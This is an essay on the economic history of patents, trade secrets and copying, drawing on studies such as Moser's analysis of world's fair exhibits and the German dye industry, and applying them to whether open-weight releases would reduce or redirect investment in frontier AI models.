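# What the economic history of knowledge diffusion implies for the spread of AI capabilities

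## How technical knowledge is owned, hidden and copied

Technical knowledge is knowledge of how to make or do something, such as how to dye cloth so that it keeps its colour, build an engine, or train a language model. Economic historians study its diffusion, meaning its spread from those who first have it to others who can use it. Firms and governments have long tried to slow or speed this spread by patenting inventions, keeping them secret, copying those of rivals, publishing them freely and, occasionally, forcing owners to share. The makers of artificial intelligence (AI) now face the same choices. A handful of companies train the most capable models. Some offer them only through a paid service, others let anyone download them, and governments disagree over which practice to encourage.

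### Why knowledge is an unusual good

Any number of people can use an idea at once without leaving less for anyone, whereas a ton of coal can be burned only once. Economists call goods like ideas nonrival. David (2003), in *The Economic Logic of “Open Science”*, explains the term with Thomas Jefferson's 1813 remark that a man who lights his taper at another's leaves the first flame as bright as before. A discovery may be very expensive to make, but each later use costs next to nothing. David concedes that people often need training before they can use an idea. Teaching someone calculus is expensive, but the expense comes once per learner, who can then keep using it at no further cost.

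Knowledge is also hard to keep from others. A firm that sells a product shows its rivals that it can be made, and David points out that knowing this is a step toward finding out how. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, adds that workers who change employers take what they know with them.

### The dilemma of Nelson and Arrow

The economists Richard Nelson (1959) and Kenneth Arrow (1962) argued that if passing on an idea costs nothing, society gets the most from it by letting everyone use it free. But someone who expects to give an idea away has no commercial reason to pay for finding it. Private inventors therefore need some way to charge, and any charge keeps out users who could have been served at no cost. Lawyers call this the tradeoff between incentives and access. *The Incentives/Access Tradeoff* (Barnes, 2010) notes that debates about it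 often turn ideological because the balance is so hard to strike.

A hypothetical example based on Arrow's model illustrates the problem. Many competing firms make a good for $60 a unit and sell it at cost. Buyers want 100 units minus one for each dollar of the price, so they buy 40. Someone then finds a process that cuts the cost to $50. If every firm can use the process for free, the price falls to $50, sales rise to 50 units, buyers gain $450 in total, and the inventor earns nothing. If the inventor instead patents the process and charges a royalty of $10 a unit, the price stays at $60, sales stay at 40 units, and the inventor earns $400. The $50 difference is what buyers would have gained on the ten extra units. Society gives up that $50 to get the invention, assuming the inventor would not have worked for less.

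In Arrow's model, a monopolist also has less reason to invent than an outsider who licenses the invention to competing firms. If one monopolist supplies the same market and nobody else can invent, it sells 20 units at $80 before the invention, for a profit of $400. With the new process, it sells 25 units at $75, for a profit of $625. The invention is worth only $225 to the monopolist, against $400 to the outsider, because the monopolist is partly replacing profits it already had. However, Arrow allowed that a monopolist may find it easier to keep the gains from an invention. Economists call the extent to which an inventor can keep an invention's value appropriability.

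Knowledge is hard to sell, even for those willing to sell it. Arrow observed that a buyer cannot judge what information is worth until he has it, and by then he has it without paying. Without legal protection, the first customer can also reproduce the information at little cost and undercut the seller. A patent holder also could not collect from everyone who benefits. In Arrow's example, tests show that a metal resists high heat. Users of the metal should pay for that discovery, but so should the next inventor, who is led by the result to test chemically related metals, and so should anyone who profits from those. Patent law does not attempt to work out all these payments. Basic research therefore suffers most, because its results serve mainly as inputs to other research. Arrow concluded that government or some other body outside the profit system would have to fund some invention.

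In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) stood by most of what he had written decades earlier, but made some corrections. He now thought that both papers treated universities and public laboratories too much as repairs to a failing market, when they are part of the process of technical advance from the start. He had also wrongly assumed that nobody could patent basic scientific findings; purified proteins, for example, had been patented. He still thought such patents harmful. Most analyses of patents consider a finished product, where the harm from protection is a higher price. If the patent covers a tool for further research, its owner can decide who gets to look for improvements, and the presumption that patents speed up technology "may be quite wrong". His worry is about follow-on innovation, meaning invention that builds on an earlier invention,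 which is very common in AI.

### Four ways to control an idea

Countries address the dilemma with an intellectual property (IP) regime, the patent, copyright, trade-secret and contract rules that determine who may use an idea.

A patent lets an inventor stop others from making, using or selling an invention that is new, useful and not obvious. In most countries it lasts up to 20 years from filing. In return, the inventor must publish enough detail for someone skilled in the field to reproduce the invention, so a patent spreads knowledge of the invention while restricting its use.

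Copyright covers expression, such as the wording of a manual or the text of a computer program, but not the underlying method, so a competitor can write new code that does the same job without infringing. Copyright begins as soon as an author records the work, whether or not it is published, and lasts far longer than a patent. In the United States and the European Union, the usual term is the author's life plus 70 years. For works that employees write for an American company, it is 95 years from publication or 120 years from creation, whichever ends first.

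A trade secret is confidential information that is valuable because competitors lack it. Protection has no fixed term and requires no disclosure, but it ends permanently if the secret becomes public. The law punishes theft and breach of confidence, but it generally allows rivals to discover the same information independently or work it out by taking apart a product bought on the open market.

Contracts fill some of the gaps. For as long as an agreement runs, an employer can require staff to keep information secret, and a seller can restrict how customers use a product. The parties decide what the contract discloses. However, a contract binds only those who agreed to it. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) describe a customer who posts an AI model's answers online. A competitor who finds them there never accepted the developer's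 terms.

### Invention, diffusion and catch-up

Arguments about IP often mix up three effects a law may have, each of which needs separate evidence. The law may increase invention. It may speed diffusion, so that more people use what already exists. Or it may help catch-up, in which a lagging country or firm approaches the leader's technical level.

A policy can help with one of invention, diffusion and catch-up while hurting another. A country that ignores foreign patents might catch up quickly while adding nothing to the world's stock of inventions. A stronger patent law might encourage new techniques but keep most firms from using them for years. Diffusion can also happen without catch-up. A bank in a country without an AI industry can pay for access to a leading model and have it answering customers within weeks, without bringing the country any closer to building one. To get from use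 to catch-up, a country needs absorptive capacity, meaning the skills, equipment and institutions to make use of outside knowledge. So evidence that weak patents helped a country industrialise does not show that they increased invention, and a count of new patents is little guide to who got to use the inventions.

### What an AI developer has that could spread

Frontier developers are companies, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, that train models at or near the highest capability of the day. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) distinguished two kinds of assets these companies could lose, the models themselves and the algorithms, data and hardware used to make them.

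The finished model is a file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Toner put the file for a leading model at several terabytes, small enough for a hard drive or two, and the cost of training at tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Whoever obtains the file has the model's abilities without having to hire a team, spend months on the work or pay for training. The copy is exact and the original loses nothing, so the file is about as close to Jefferson's taper as an industrial asset can come. *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for guarding weights against theft, describes a competitor's marginal cost of reusing a stolen model as negligible. That is right about the file, which is nonrival, but too strong about running the model, because computing is rival and every answer takes chip time and electricity that nobody else can then use.

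Toner calls the methods for building AI models "algorithmic secrets". They include a model's design, the sequence of training steps and bits of practical know-how. Some fit into a single sentence, and researchers who change jobs often take them along. Some of this knowledge is codified, meaning it is written down well enough for a stranger to use, and some is tacit, meaning people hold it and pass it on by working together. Training data includes trillions of words of text from the internet and elsewhere, plus examples and ratings that people produce for training. A stolen chip design is of limited use without a leading-edge factory, and the Taiwanese company TSMC operates most of those.

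Thieves have already gone after each of the inputs to AI. Toner lists three cases. In 2023, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details of how the company builds its technology. In January 2026, Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, was convicted largely on the basis of files about Google's AI chips. Also in 2026, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, a supplier of training data.

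The law protects these assets unevenly, and it protects the most valuable one, model weights, poorly. Henderson and Lemley think that American copyright probably does not cover weights. Copyright requires a human author, but people choose only the data and the method, and an automated process sets the billions of numbers. The numbers also work as a procedure for turning inputs into outputs, and the copyright statute excludes procedures. Courts do protect object code, the ones and zeros in which ordinary software runs, although hardly anyone can read it. Henderson and Lemley say weights differ because object code is a translation of text that a programmer wrote, and weights are not translated from any such text.

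*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) notes that there is still no settled precedent. In *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression*, Franceschelli, Cevenini and Musolesi (2024) see more room in the *sui generis* right, which protects investment in a database under European law whether or not the result is creative. Developers have reason to be careful, because a company could claim that its weights store text it owns, but this is much the same argument that authors who sue AI companies make about their own books. According to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), the US Copyright Office considers anything contained in a model's weights to be a fixed copy, though no case law supports this view.

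That leaves secrecy as the main protection, and some developers choose to give it up. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service, whereas anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) uses a stricter definition of open-weight, which also requires the release to include the tokenizer (which cuts text into the units a model reads), a full account of the model's architecture and enough code to run it. The training data and methods can stay private, which is one reason "open-weight" differs from "open source". Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Untangling AI Openness* (2026), would replace the two-way split with a separate grade for each component. They point out that a model with open weights is still constrained if it runs only on a few proprietary chip clusters.

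Open-weight releases often come with conditions. Meta's Llama 3 licence, for instance, forbids using the model to improve competing language models, as ICLE's *A Framework for Understanding and Evaluating AI Commercialization Strategies* reports. It is doubtful that such conditions are enforceable. An open licence permits what copyright would otherwise forbid, so if copyright doesn't cover the model, the licence has little to permit. In 2023 Meta sent takedown notices to websites hosting unofficial copies of an earlier Llama model, but it eventually gave up as the copies multiplied and recipients contested the notices. As of late 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued to enforce its rules on responsible use.

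The table below is a rough summary for the United States, combining Toner's list of assets with the legal interpretations of Henderson and Lemley and of ICLE. In the row on outputs, "distillation" means training one model on the outputs of another.

| Asset | Main legal cover | What the cover leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a closed model | Trade secret | Little remains once the file is public |
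| Weights of an open-weight model | Licence terms | The copyright behind the licence may not exist |
| Training methods | Trade secret; patents on some algorithms and architectures | Staff leave, and rivals may find the same method |
| Program code | Copyright | A rival can write new code for the same job |
| Training data | Trade secret; at best a thin copyright in the selection | Much of the text belongs to other people |
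| Model outputs | Terms of service | Only the customer is bound, which makes distillation hard to stop |
| Chips | Patents and trade secrets in the design; export controls on some chips | A patent does not stop a lawful buyer from using the chip |

Much of the historical evidence on patents, secrecy and copying concerns machines, chemical processes and the people who ran them. Someone who copied the drawing of a machine still had to build it and learn to work it, whereas a copied file of model weights is complete and needs only the chips to run it. Training methods look more like the older case, since much of the know-how is held by the people who use them, and advanced chips are among the hardest machines to make. A finding about earlier technologies could therefore hold for one of these assets and fail for another.

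## What patent laws did to invention

### How long should a patent last?

In 1969 the economist William Nordhaus set out the tradeoff governments face in deciding how long patents should last. A longer patent raises the profit an inventor can expect, so more inventions become worth making. But it also keeps prices high for longer, including for inventions that people would have made even with a shorter patent.

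Each added year of patent protection is worth less to the inventor than the one before. Suppose a patented machine earns $100,000 in its first year and 10% less each year as newer machines displace it. A 14-year patent brings in about $771,000 and a 20-year patent about $878,000. The longer patent earns the inventor 14% more, but buyers pay the monopoly price for six more years. At some point, another year of protection encourages too little new invention to justify the cost to buyers.

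Nordhaus treated each invention separately. Suzanne Scotchmer objected in 1991 that inventions build on one another, so a strong right for the first inventor works like a tax on later inventors. Suppose a first invention costs $8 million to make and earns $10 million if the law protects it, but $5 million if rivals may copy it. An improvement on it costs $4 million and is worth $7 million to whoever makes it. If the law protects the first invention, its owner can charge the second inventor a licence fee.

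| Rule | First inventor's profit | Second inventor's profit | Inventions made |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | Would lose $3 million, so does not invent | Has nothing to improve | None |
| Protection, fee of $5 million | $2 million | Would lose $2 million, so does not invent | One |
| Protection, fee of $2 million | $4 million | $1 million | Both |

The first inventor may ask for $5 million and get nothing, even though $2 million was available, because they do not know the second inventor's costs or because they hope to make the improvement later without competition. Timing can also prevent a deal. If the second inventor spends the $4 million before asking for a licence, the two are bargaining over an improvement worth $7 million, and an even split gives each $3.5 million. The second inventor can foresee that this will not cover the $4 million, so never starts. Scotchmer therefore stressed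 agreements reached before the research begins.

Small changes to the numbers reverse the lesson. If the first invention cost $4 million, its inventor would make it without protection, and the second inventor could build on it for free. If it cost $11 million, even a protected inventor would earn $1 million less than that, and both inventions would be made only if the second inventor paid the first a licence fee of $1 million to $3 million. So whether protection helps depends on what an invention costs and how much its inventor can earn while others are free to copy it.

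### Counting inventions at the world's fairs

Patent records cannot show how much people invent without patents. For *How Do Patent Laws Influence Innovation?* (2003), the economic historian Petra Moser used the catalogues of two world's fairs, held at London's Crystal Palace in 1851 and in Philadelphia in 1876. A typical entry gave the exhibitor's name and address, a short description of the invention and any patent on it. Moser sorted 32,952 exhibits by country and industry. The catalogues also give some idea of the inventions' quality, because committees in each country turned down more than two thirds of applicants and the fairs awarded prizes for novelty and usefulness.

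The period suits the question because patent laws differed so much between countries. In 1851, Britain and the United States granted patents for 14 years, while Switzerland and Denmark granted none. The Netherlands abolished patents in 1869, and Switzerland still had none in 1876. These differences came more from legal tradition and politics than from views about what inventors needed. Patenting abroad was prohibitively expensive, so inventors depended mainly on their own country's law.

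Countries without patents still produced many inventions. Moser's later review, *Patents and Innovation in Economic History*, compares twelve northern European countries at the 1851 fair. Switzerland, which had no patent law, sent 110 exhibits per million people, against a median of 36, and won 47 prizes per million, against a median of 11. Even where patents were available, most inventors did without them. Only 11% of British exhibits at the fair had a patent. The share was 15% among prize-winners, so the low figure is not explained only by inventions too trivial to protect.

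Inventors who relied on secrecy might have stayed away from a public fair, or hidden what mattered most. A Danish firm, Drewsen & Sons, exhibited machine-glazed paper but not the machine. But leaving out secret inventions would make patents look more common among inventions than they were, so this bias works against Moser's conclusion.

The kind of invention varied with patent law. In 1851, a quarter of the exhibits from countries without patents were scientific instruments, compared with at most a seventh of those from other countries. Countries without patents showed much less machinery, especially for factories and farms. The share of Dutch exhibits in food processing rose from 11% before the Netherlands abolished patents to 37% afterward.

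Moser's explanation is that inventors moved to fields where they could keep secrets. A customer who buys a machine can take it apart and build another, but one who buys a tin of food learns little about how the manufacturer prepared it. Patenting rates fit this account. Exhibitors had patents on nearly 40% of manufacturing machinery but only about 10% of scientific instruments. So if patents were abolished, a machine builder would lose most of the reward for a new design, while a food processor would lose very little.

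The length of a patent can also influence what people invent, because lengthening all patents equally benefits some industries more than others. In Moser's model, some inventions earn a lot at first but go out of date quickly, while others earn less at first but last longer. Suppose a new chemical earns $100,000 in its first year and half as much each year after, and a new machine earns $60,000 and then 10% less each year. Under a three-year patent, the chemical earns $175,000 and the machine about $163,000. Under a four-year patent, the machine earns more, about $206,000 compared with $188,000 for the chemical.

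Moser found no evidence that patent laws raised the amount of invention, but strong evidence that they changed its direction. The first finding is weaker because each fair had only two countries without patents, both small, and a comparison of a dozen countries could easily miss a moderate effect. Switzerland also had many watchmakers, who might have produced many instruments under any law, and the lack of patents left Swiss firms free to adopt foreign inventions. The Dutch case is more convincing about direction because it compares the same country before and after its government changed patent law for political reasons. Even so, other things in the Netherlands also changed in the 25 years between the two fairs.

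### The case for cheap patents

Perhaps patents did so little in the 1851 data because European patents were badly designed. A British patent was slow to get and cost more than most craftsmen earned in a year, while an American citizen paid about $30. The economic historians Zorina Khan and Kenneth Sokoloff argue that low fees opened invention to people of ordinary means, who could raise money on a patent or sell it to someone better placed to use it. From 1836, American examiners also checked whether an invention was new, which made patents safer to buy. Using patents from 1790 to 1850, Khan and Sokoloff showed that patenting rose as fees fell. Sokoloff had earlier used American patents to show that inventors responded to the prospect of profit.

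This is good evidence that fees affect who uses a patent system, but weaker evidence that they affect how much people invent, because lower fees also lead people to patent things they would have invented anyway. According to Moser, most innovations went unpatented even where fees were low. The American system was also cheap only for Americans. In the 1850s it charged British inventors $500 and other foreigners $300, which probably discouraged them from patenting there and so made their inventions easier to copy. This weak protection of foreigners may have helped American industry as much as the strong protection of citizens did.

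Josh Lerner's *Patent Protection and Innovation over 150 Years* (2002) examines 177 changes in patent law across 60 countries. A change in the law can affect how many patents people file in a country without affecting how much they invent, so Lerner also counted the patents that the country's residents took out in Britain. When a country strengthened protection, foreigners filed more patents there, but its own residents did not patent more in Britain. Stronger protection seems to have attracted foreign patents without making residents more inventive.

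Lerner's measure captures only inventions worth patenting abroad, and it covers just a few years on either side of each reform, so it would miss an industry that took decades to grow. Governments may also have reformed their laws when invention was already slowing. But Lerner's study and Moser's use different data and have different weaknesses, and neither found the rise in domestic invention that Nordhaus's theory predicts.

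### What firms rely on instead

Surveys of research managers help explain why. For *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (1987), Levin, Klevorick, Nelson and Winter asked about 650 managers in American manufacturing to rate, from one to seven, how well different methods protected the returns from innovation. For new products, patents averaged 4.3, being first to market 5.4, and sales and service efforts 5.6. For new production processes, patents averaged 3.5 and secrecy 4.3.

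In *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (2000), Cohen, Nelson and Walsh reported similar answers from a 1994 survey of 1,478 laboratories. On average, respondents considered secrecy effective for about 51% of their product innovations, a head start for 53% and patents for 35%. Many firms patented anyway, often to block competitors or to have something to trade in negotiations. Such patents can impose Scotchmer's tax on later inventors while adding little to the original incentive to invent.

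Drug companies rely on patents far more than most firms. They spend years on trials before the first sale, and afterwards a competent chemist can analyse a tablet and make the same molecule. Neither secrecy nor a head start can be counted on to recover the cost of the trials. Patents matter most for inventions that are expensive to develop, cheap to copy and impossible to conceal, so they can have a weak effect on average across all industries and a very large one in a few.

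### Would open weights redirect investment in AI or reduce it?

AI developers are in much the same position as inventors in Switzerland were. They have little legal protection for their weights, so they depend on secrecy and on staying ahead, and those that publish their weights give up the secrecy. The worry is that nobody will pay to train new models if anyone can offer last year's best one for little more than the cost of running it.

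Christian Catalini, who studies the economics of innovation at MIT Sloan, rejects that worry in *No, Anthropic Won't Be the Only Company Left* (2026). He argues that open weights "would only affect" the direction of investment. Free models make new uses of AI affordable, which gives chipmakers, application companies and governments reasons to pay for more models. Frontier developers lose ordinary business and concentrate on work where a small lead is still worth a lot, such as cybersecurity. They also move into biology and medicine, where a patent can turn a small lead into a lasting right to exclude others. Catalini has taken a side in this debate by signing Mozilla's *Statement from Economists on the Importance of Open Source AI*, which urges governments to promote open-source AI.

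The claim has the same form as Moser's finding, and the part about direction is plausible. An AI company that moves into drug discovery because it can patent drugs is choosing a field where it can protect its inventions, as Dutch inventors did when they moved into food processing, where they could keep theirs secret. Developers already treat their models differently according to what they can earn from them. *Edition 15* (Patience, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Meta released Muse Wonder, its first frontier model, as a closed product. Three days later it gave away the weights of another model, Muse Spark Open.

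There is much less evidence that the amount of investment would stay at the same level. Swiss inventors had no patents, but they could still keep their methods secret, and Moser's explanation depends on that. The modern counterpart of a Swiss food manufacturer is therefore a closed AI developer, which sells the output and keeps the process secret. The evidence from the fairs shows that people kept inventing without patents when they could rely on secrecy, but it doesn't show what happens when inventors have neither.

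A rival's open release affects the price a closed developer can charge, though it does not expose that developer's own weights. Patience argues that open-weight models limit what closed developers can charge even if few customers switch. So far the limit has not been very tight. MIT Sloan describes research on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives customers access to many models. Between May and September 2025, closed models handled about 80% of the text there and took 96% of the revenue, although open models were cheaper. Investment could keep growing because closed developers were still collecting nearly all the revenue, so that growth is a poor guide to what investors would do if open models took most of that revenue away.

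Catalini's historical examples do not fill the gap. He cites estimates that American railways in 1890 returned just 3.5% a year to their owners but 48% to society as a whole. More than 100 railway companies went into receivership after the panic of 1893, but the tracks stayed in use. The public can therefore benefit greatly from an investment that disappoints its investors. But those investors had expected higher returns, and they might have built far less track if they had known they would earn only 3.5%. Another of his examples, the steam engine firm Boulton & Watt, held a patent for decades, so it cannot show how much people would have invested without one.

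### Workshops and training runs

Cost is the biggest difference between the fairs and frontier AI. Moser counted exhibits, not money, so an improved barometer counted as much in her figures as a steam engine. Some exhibits were ambitious, such as the colossal steam engine that powered the Philadelphia fair and a model in London of a 770-metre suspension bridge. But many came from workshops, where an inventor might risk a few months' work and could hope to recover it before imitators caught up. These inventions were often like the first one in the earlier example, which cost $4 million and earned $5 million without protection, but on a much smaller scale. Removing patents does little harm to such inventions because they can make a profit without them.

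Frontier models differ in how much they cost to train and run. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) describes training runs that occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months, and notes that running the finished model is also expensive, unlike running most free software. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training a frontier model has multiplied by about 2.4 each year since 2016, according to Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture*. At that rate, a developer that spends $100 million on a run would spend more than $1 billion within three years. Unless the earnings from an unprotected model grew as fast, they would soon fail to cover the cost, even if they covered it comfortably at first.

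Among older industries, pharmaceuticals seem a closer match for the largest training runs than scientific instruments, because most of the money is spent before the first sale and copying the weights costs almost nothing once they are public. A closed developer can keep its weights secret, which a drug company cannot do with a molecule. An open-weight developer has neither secrecy nor a reliable legal right to prevent copying, and no industry in the surveys had costs this large with so little protection.

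The fairs are a better guide to what people build on top of models. Adapting a model to a hospital's records or writing software to run it on a laptop costs a tiny fraction of what the original training did, and small teams can do it. Here Scotchmer's argument favours open weights, because a later inventor can start without negotiating a fee or asking permission. Openness could well increase this kind of follow-on innovation even if it reduced spending on new frontier models. A forecast that total investment will not fall could therefore be right even if investment in frontier models fell sharply.

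Follow-on work does not necessarily repay whoever paid for the weights. *Open Weight Durability* (2026) grants that developers of open models once gained from tools that volunteers built, such as llama.cpp, a program for running models quickly. But models have become largely interchangeable, and much the same tools now work with closed ones. The essay favors having companies such as Nvidia train open models, which give customers something to run on Nvidia's chips. In the earlier example, the unprotected first invention lost $3 million. A chipmaker that earned another $4 million from extra chip sales would come out $1 million ahead and could let everyone copy the invention. If the invention cost $19 million, the same chipmaker would need $14 million in extra sales to break even.

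## Countries that caught up by copying

A country that invents little can still grow rich by using what others have invented, and it may do so sooner if it doesn't protect foreigners' ideas. Moser notes that as early as 1474, Venetian patent law gave exclusive rights to anyone who brought in a new technology, whether or not that person had invented it. In the nineteenth century the United States, Switzerland and the German states all protected foreign inventors poorly, and by 1914 all three were rich industrial economies. It is easy to show that they copied, but much harder to show that weak protection was the reason they caught up, because each had other advantages.

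### The United States and Switzerland

From 1793 to 1836, a foreigner living abroad could not get an American patent. After that, a British subject could get one for $500, nearly seventeen times what a citizen paid, until Congress dropped the surcharge in 1861. Moser points out that the highest fee fell on the inventors with the most advanced technology, but treats its effect on American industry as a question for research. High tariffs, cheap land and skilled immigrants such as the cotton spinner Samuel Slater were helping American manufacturers at the same time. In the 1850s, after visitors to the Crystal Palace admired McCormick's reaper and Colt's revolver, Parliament set up a commission to study American factories.

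Foreign authors had no American copyright until 1891, so anyone in the United States could print a British book without paying. Larger publishers often paid authors anyway for early proofs, so they could reach the shops before their rivals. Zorina Khan concluded in a 2004 paper, *Does Copyright Piracy Pay?*, that the United States gained from this trade. The gain went to readers and printers, and many of the books were fiction. Her result is good evidence that piracy spread books, but it has little bearing on whether factories improved.

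Switzerland is a cleaner case because it had no patents until 1888. Even then, the law covered only inventions that could be shown in a physical model, which excluded chemical processes until full protection came in 1907. Swiss firms did well in the fields the law left open, and Moser mentions milk chocolate and ready-made meals. There is also direct evidence that patent law led dye makers to move. A French patent on fuchsine, a magenta dye, covered the substance itself, so a French chemist who found a better way to make it still could not sell it. Some French dye makers moved to Basel, where they could, and by 1913 Switzerland was making more synthetic dye than Britain. Basel was also attractive because it had good chemists nearby and silk-ribbon weavers who needed dyes.

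### How the German dye makers began

Of the two claims made about German copying, the one about dyes and patents is better supported than the one about books and copyright.

In 1856 the English chemist William Perkin made mauve, the first commercially successful synthetic dye, and patented it in Britain. French chemists followed with fuchsine. Most German states granted patents of some kind, but members of the German customs union had agreed in 1842 that a patent in one state could not keep out goods made in another. BASF, Bayer and Hoechst all started between 1863 and 1865, and all three began with dyes that British and French chemists had discovered. By the mid-1870s, German firms made about half of the world's synthetic dyes. Germany passed its first national patent law in 1877.

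Johann Peter Murmann, in *Knowledge and Competitive Advantage* (2003), argues that German dye firms benefited because patent protection came after a period of legal copying. While copying was legal, many firms entered the industry and competition drove out the weaker ones. The survivors were large and skilled enough to profit from patents. The 1877 law protected a chemical process but not the chemical itself, so a firm could sell a rival's dye if it found another way to make it. This gave firms a reason to hire many chemists, both to find new ways to make existing dyes and to patent the alternatives before anyone else did.

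So German firms did learn by copying. It is less clear whether they could have overtaken Britain without weak patents. Britain had the inventor, the coal tar and the world's largest textile industry, but Germany's universities trained far more chemists. The Netherlands offers a rough test, because it abolished patents just as chemists learned to synthesise alizarin, the red dye in madder root. Dutch farmers grew a great deal of madder, so Dutch businessmen had good reason to take an interest, and they were free to copy any foreign process. Yet they never built a synthetic dye industry of any size, which suggests that free access to a process was not enough without people who could improve on it.

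### Did cheap books industrialise Germany?

The economic historian Eckhard Höffner argued in a two-volume history of copyright (2010) that German industry caught up mainly because of the flow of specialist and technical literature in Germany. English publishers had enforceable copyrights and sold expensive books to a small number of wealthy readers. In Germany, a publisher in one state could often reprint a book from another, so publishers had to sell widely and cheaply before the pirates did. Governance Across Borders (2010), a research blog, gives Höffner's main figures: Germany published more than 14,000 titles in 1843, most of them non-fiction, while England published about 1,000.

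The difference is large even after allowing for population. Germany had at least twice as many people as England, so the gap per person was at most about seven to one. *Knowledge Explosion, in translation from der Spiegel* (2010) quotes Höffner on the description of the Germans as a people of poets and thinkers. He thinks the phrase referred to the quantity of print and had little to do with Goethe or Schiller. Authors could still earn money under weak copyright. Höffner gives the example of Sigismund Hermbstädt, a Berlin chemistry professor who earned more from a book on leather tanning than Mary Shelley did from *Frankenstein*.

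Linking this to industrial growth is a big step. The IPKat (2010), a blog by intellectual-property lawyers, soon noted inconsistencies in the thesis as *Der Spiegel* had reported it. The timing is also a problem, because German industry boomed in the 1850s, when publishing was depressed. According to German History in Documents and Images, an online collection of sources, the number of new titles was already falling before the revolution of 1848, barely rose in the following decade, and did not pass its 1843 level until 1879.

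Prussia adopted a modern copyright law in 1837 and the other German states followed. Höffner blames these laws for higher prices and a smaller market. If he is right, the fall in publishing supports his view of copyright. But Germany's fastest industrial growth came after copyright had become stronger. He could reply that engineers of the 1850s had grown up reading the books of the 1830s, which is plausible but would be very hard to test.

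Other facts also count against giving books the main credit. Britain was the leading industrial country in 1843, though it published a fraction as many titles as Germany. Germans were also literate, and a 2011 study of 334 Prussian counties by Sascha Becker, Erik Hornung and Ludger Woessmann found that counties with more schooling before industrialisation later industrialised faster outside textiles. A literate population buys more books and also runs factories better, so book sales and industry could have grown together even if the books had no effect. Most Germans could not afford to buy books and borrowed them from lending libraries. Höffner's figures establish at most that weak copyright went together with a great deal of cheap technical print, which probably helped people who were already in a position to use it.

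### Korea, Taiwan and China

The twentieth-century cases look similar at first. Korea did not allow product patents on chemicals or drugs until 1987, Taiwan until 1986 and China until 1993. In all three, many manufacturers made their own versions of foreign goods.

In a 2012 paper in *Research Policy*, Yee Kyoung Kim, Keun Lee, Walter Park and Kineung Choo used data from more than 70 countries and found that stronger patents were associated with more innovation and growth in rich countries but not in poorer ones. In poorer countries, growth was associated with utility models, sometimes called petty patents, which are cheaper and shorter than ordinary patents and cover small improvements, including ones too minor for a full patent. Among the Korean firms they followed, utility models were associated with better performance while a firm was technologically behind, and firms moved on to ordinary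 patents as they became more capable.

A Korean company that adapted a Japanese pump for local use could therefore protect the adaptation, while the Japanese company might have had little protection for the pump. The law favoured the kind of invention that Korean firms could make. Because it still protected some inventions, it resembled the American arrangement of the 1840s more than the Swiss one.

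*Do Stronger Intellectual Property Rights Increase International Technology Transfer?* (Branstetter, Fisman and Foley, 2006) provides the main evidence on the other side. It examined American multinationals with subsidiaries in sixteen countries that strengthened their intellectual property laws between 1982 and 1999, including Korea, Taiwan and China. A subsidiary usually pays its parent a royalty for using the parent's technology, so royalties give some idea of how much technology is moving. Royalties rose at the time of the reforms, and by more than 30% among companies that relied heavily on patents.

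Royalties could also have risen because parents charged more for the same technology, but the subsidiaries' own research spending rose too, which suggests that they had new technology to adapt. The increases were concentrated among the companies with the most to gain from patents, as we would expect if the reforms caused them. This is better causal evidence than a national history because it compares the same subsidiaries before and after a change in the law.

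That finding covers only technology that went from a parent company to its own subsidiary, and a local competitor might have learned less than before if copying became riskier. The 30% rise in royalties also meant more money leaving the country. NBER's *Intellectual Property Rights and International Technology Transfer* describes critics who object that stronger patents make poor countries pay such rents to multinationals. Later work by the same researchers with Kamal Saggi found that industrial activity as a whole expanded after reforms, which suggests that the losses to local imitators did not cancel the gains. But countries such as Korea had spent decades building up skills before they reformed, so patents may have brought in more technology partly because there were now engineers to use it.

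Besides copying, East Asian firms learned by licensing and buying technology. In 1976 a Taiwanese government institute licensed chip-making technology from the American company RCA and sent engineers to be trained. In 1983 Samsung bought the design of its first 64-kilobit memory chip from Micron. Both deals needed a willing seller, and a seller who expects the buyer to pass the technology on to its neighbours will ask for more money or refuse.

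### Weak protection without catch-up

Historians of economic catch-up tend to start from countries that succeeded and look for what they had in common. Suppose 32 poor countries have weak patent laws and 8 have strong ones, and a quarter of each group becomes rich. Patent law made no difference, but eight of the ten countries that became rich had weak patents. A historian who studied only those ten might well conclude that weak patents explained their success.

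Most poor countries have had weak patent protection for most of their history, so weak protection alone does not explain why some countries caught up. Ethiopia had no patent statute until 1995, Papua New Guinea had none until 2000, and Myanmar did not pass a modern one until 2019. Businesses there could copy nearly any foreign machine without infringing a local patent, yet none of the three industrialised.

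India and Brazil make a closer comparison because both weakened patents in the same industry at about the same time. India stopped granting patents on drugs themselves in the early 1970s but kept short ones on the processes for making them, while Brazil abolished both. India became one of the world's largest suppliers of generic medicines, while Brazil still imports most of the active ingredients in its drugs. India's state-owned drug makers and public laboratories trained many chemists, which gave private firms people who could work out how to make a foreign drug. Weak patents seem to have been necessary for the Indian industry's early growth, because without them the firms could not have sold what those chemists made, but Brazil's experience suggests that weak patents were not enough.

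Some countries industrialised while giving foreigners little patent protection, so strong patents are not a precondition for industrialising. Other countries copied and failed to catch up. Those failures don't prove that copying is useless, but they mean that the successes alone can't show how much weak protection helps. The cases with the best comparisons suggest that it helps most where absorptive capacity is already high.

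### Why copiers later protect ideas

Countries that copied successfully have usually adopted stronger patent and copyright protection later, for two main reasons. First, some of their firms began to invent and wanted rights of their own. The electrical manufacturer Werner Siemens, for example, led the campaign for the German patent law of 1877. Second, free copying of foreign work undercut domestic creators. American authors supported copyright for foreigners because publishers had little reason to pay an American novelist while they could print an English one for free.

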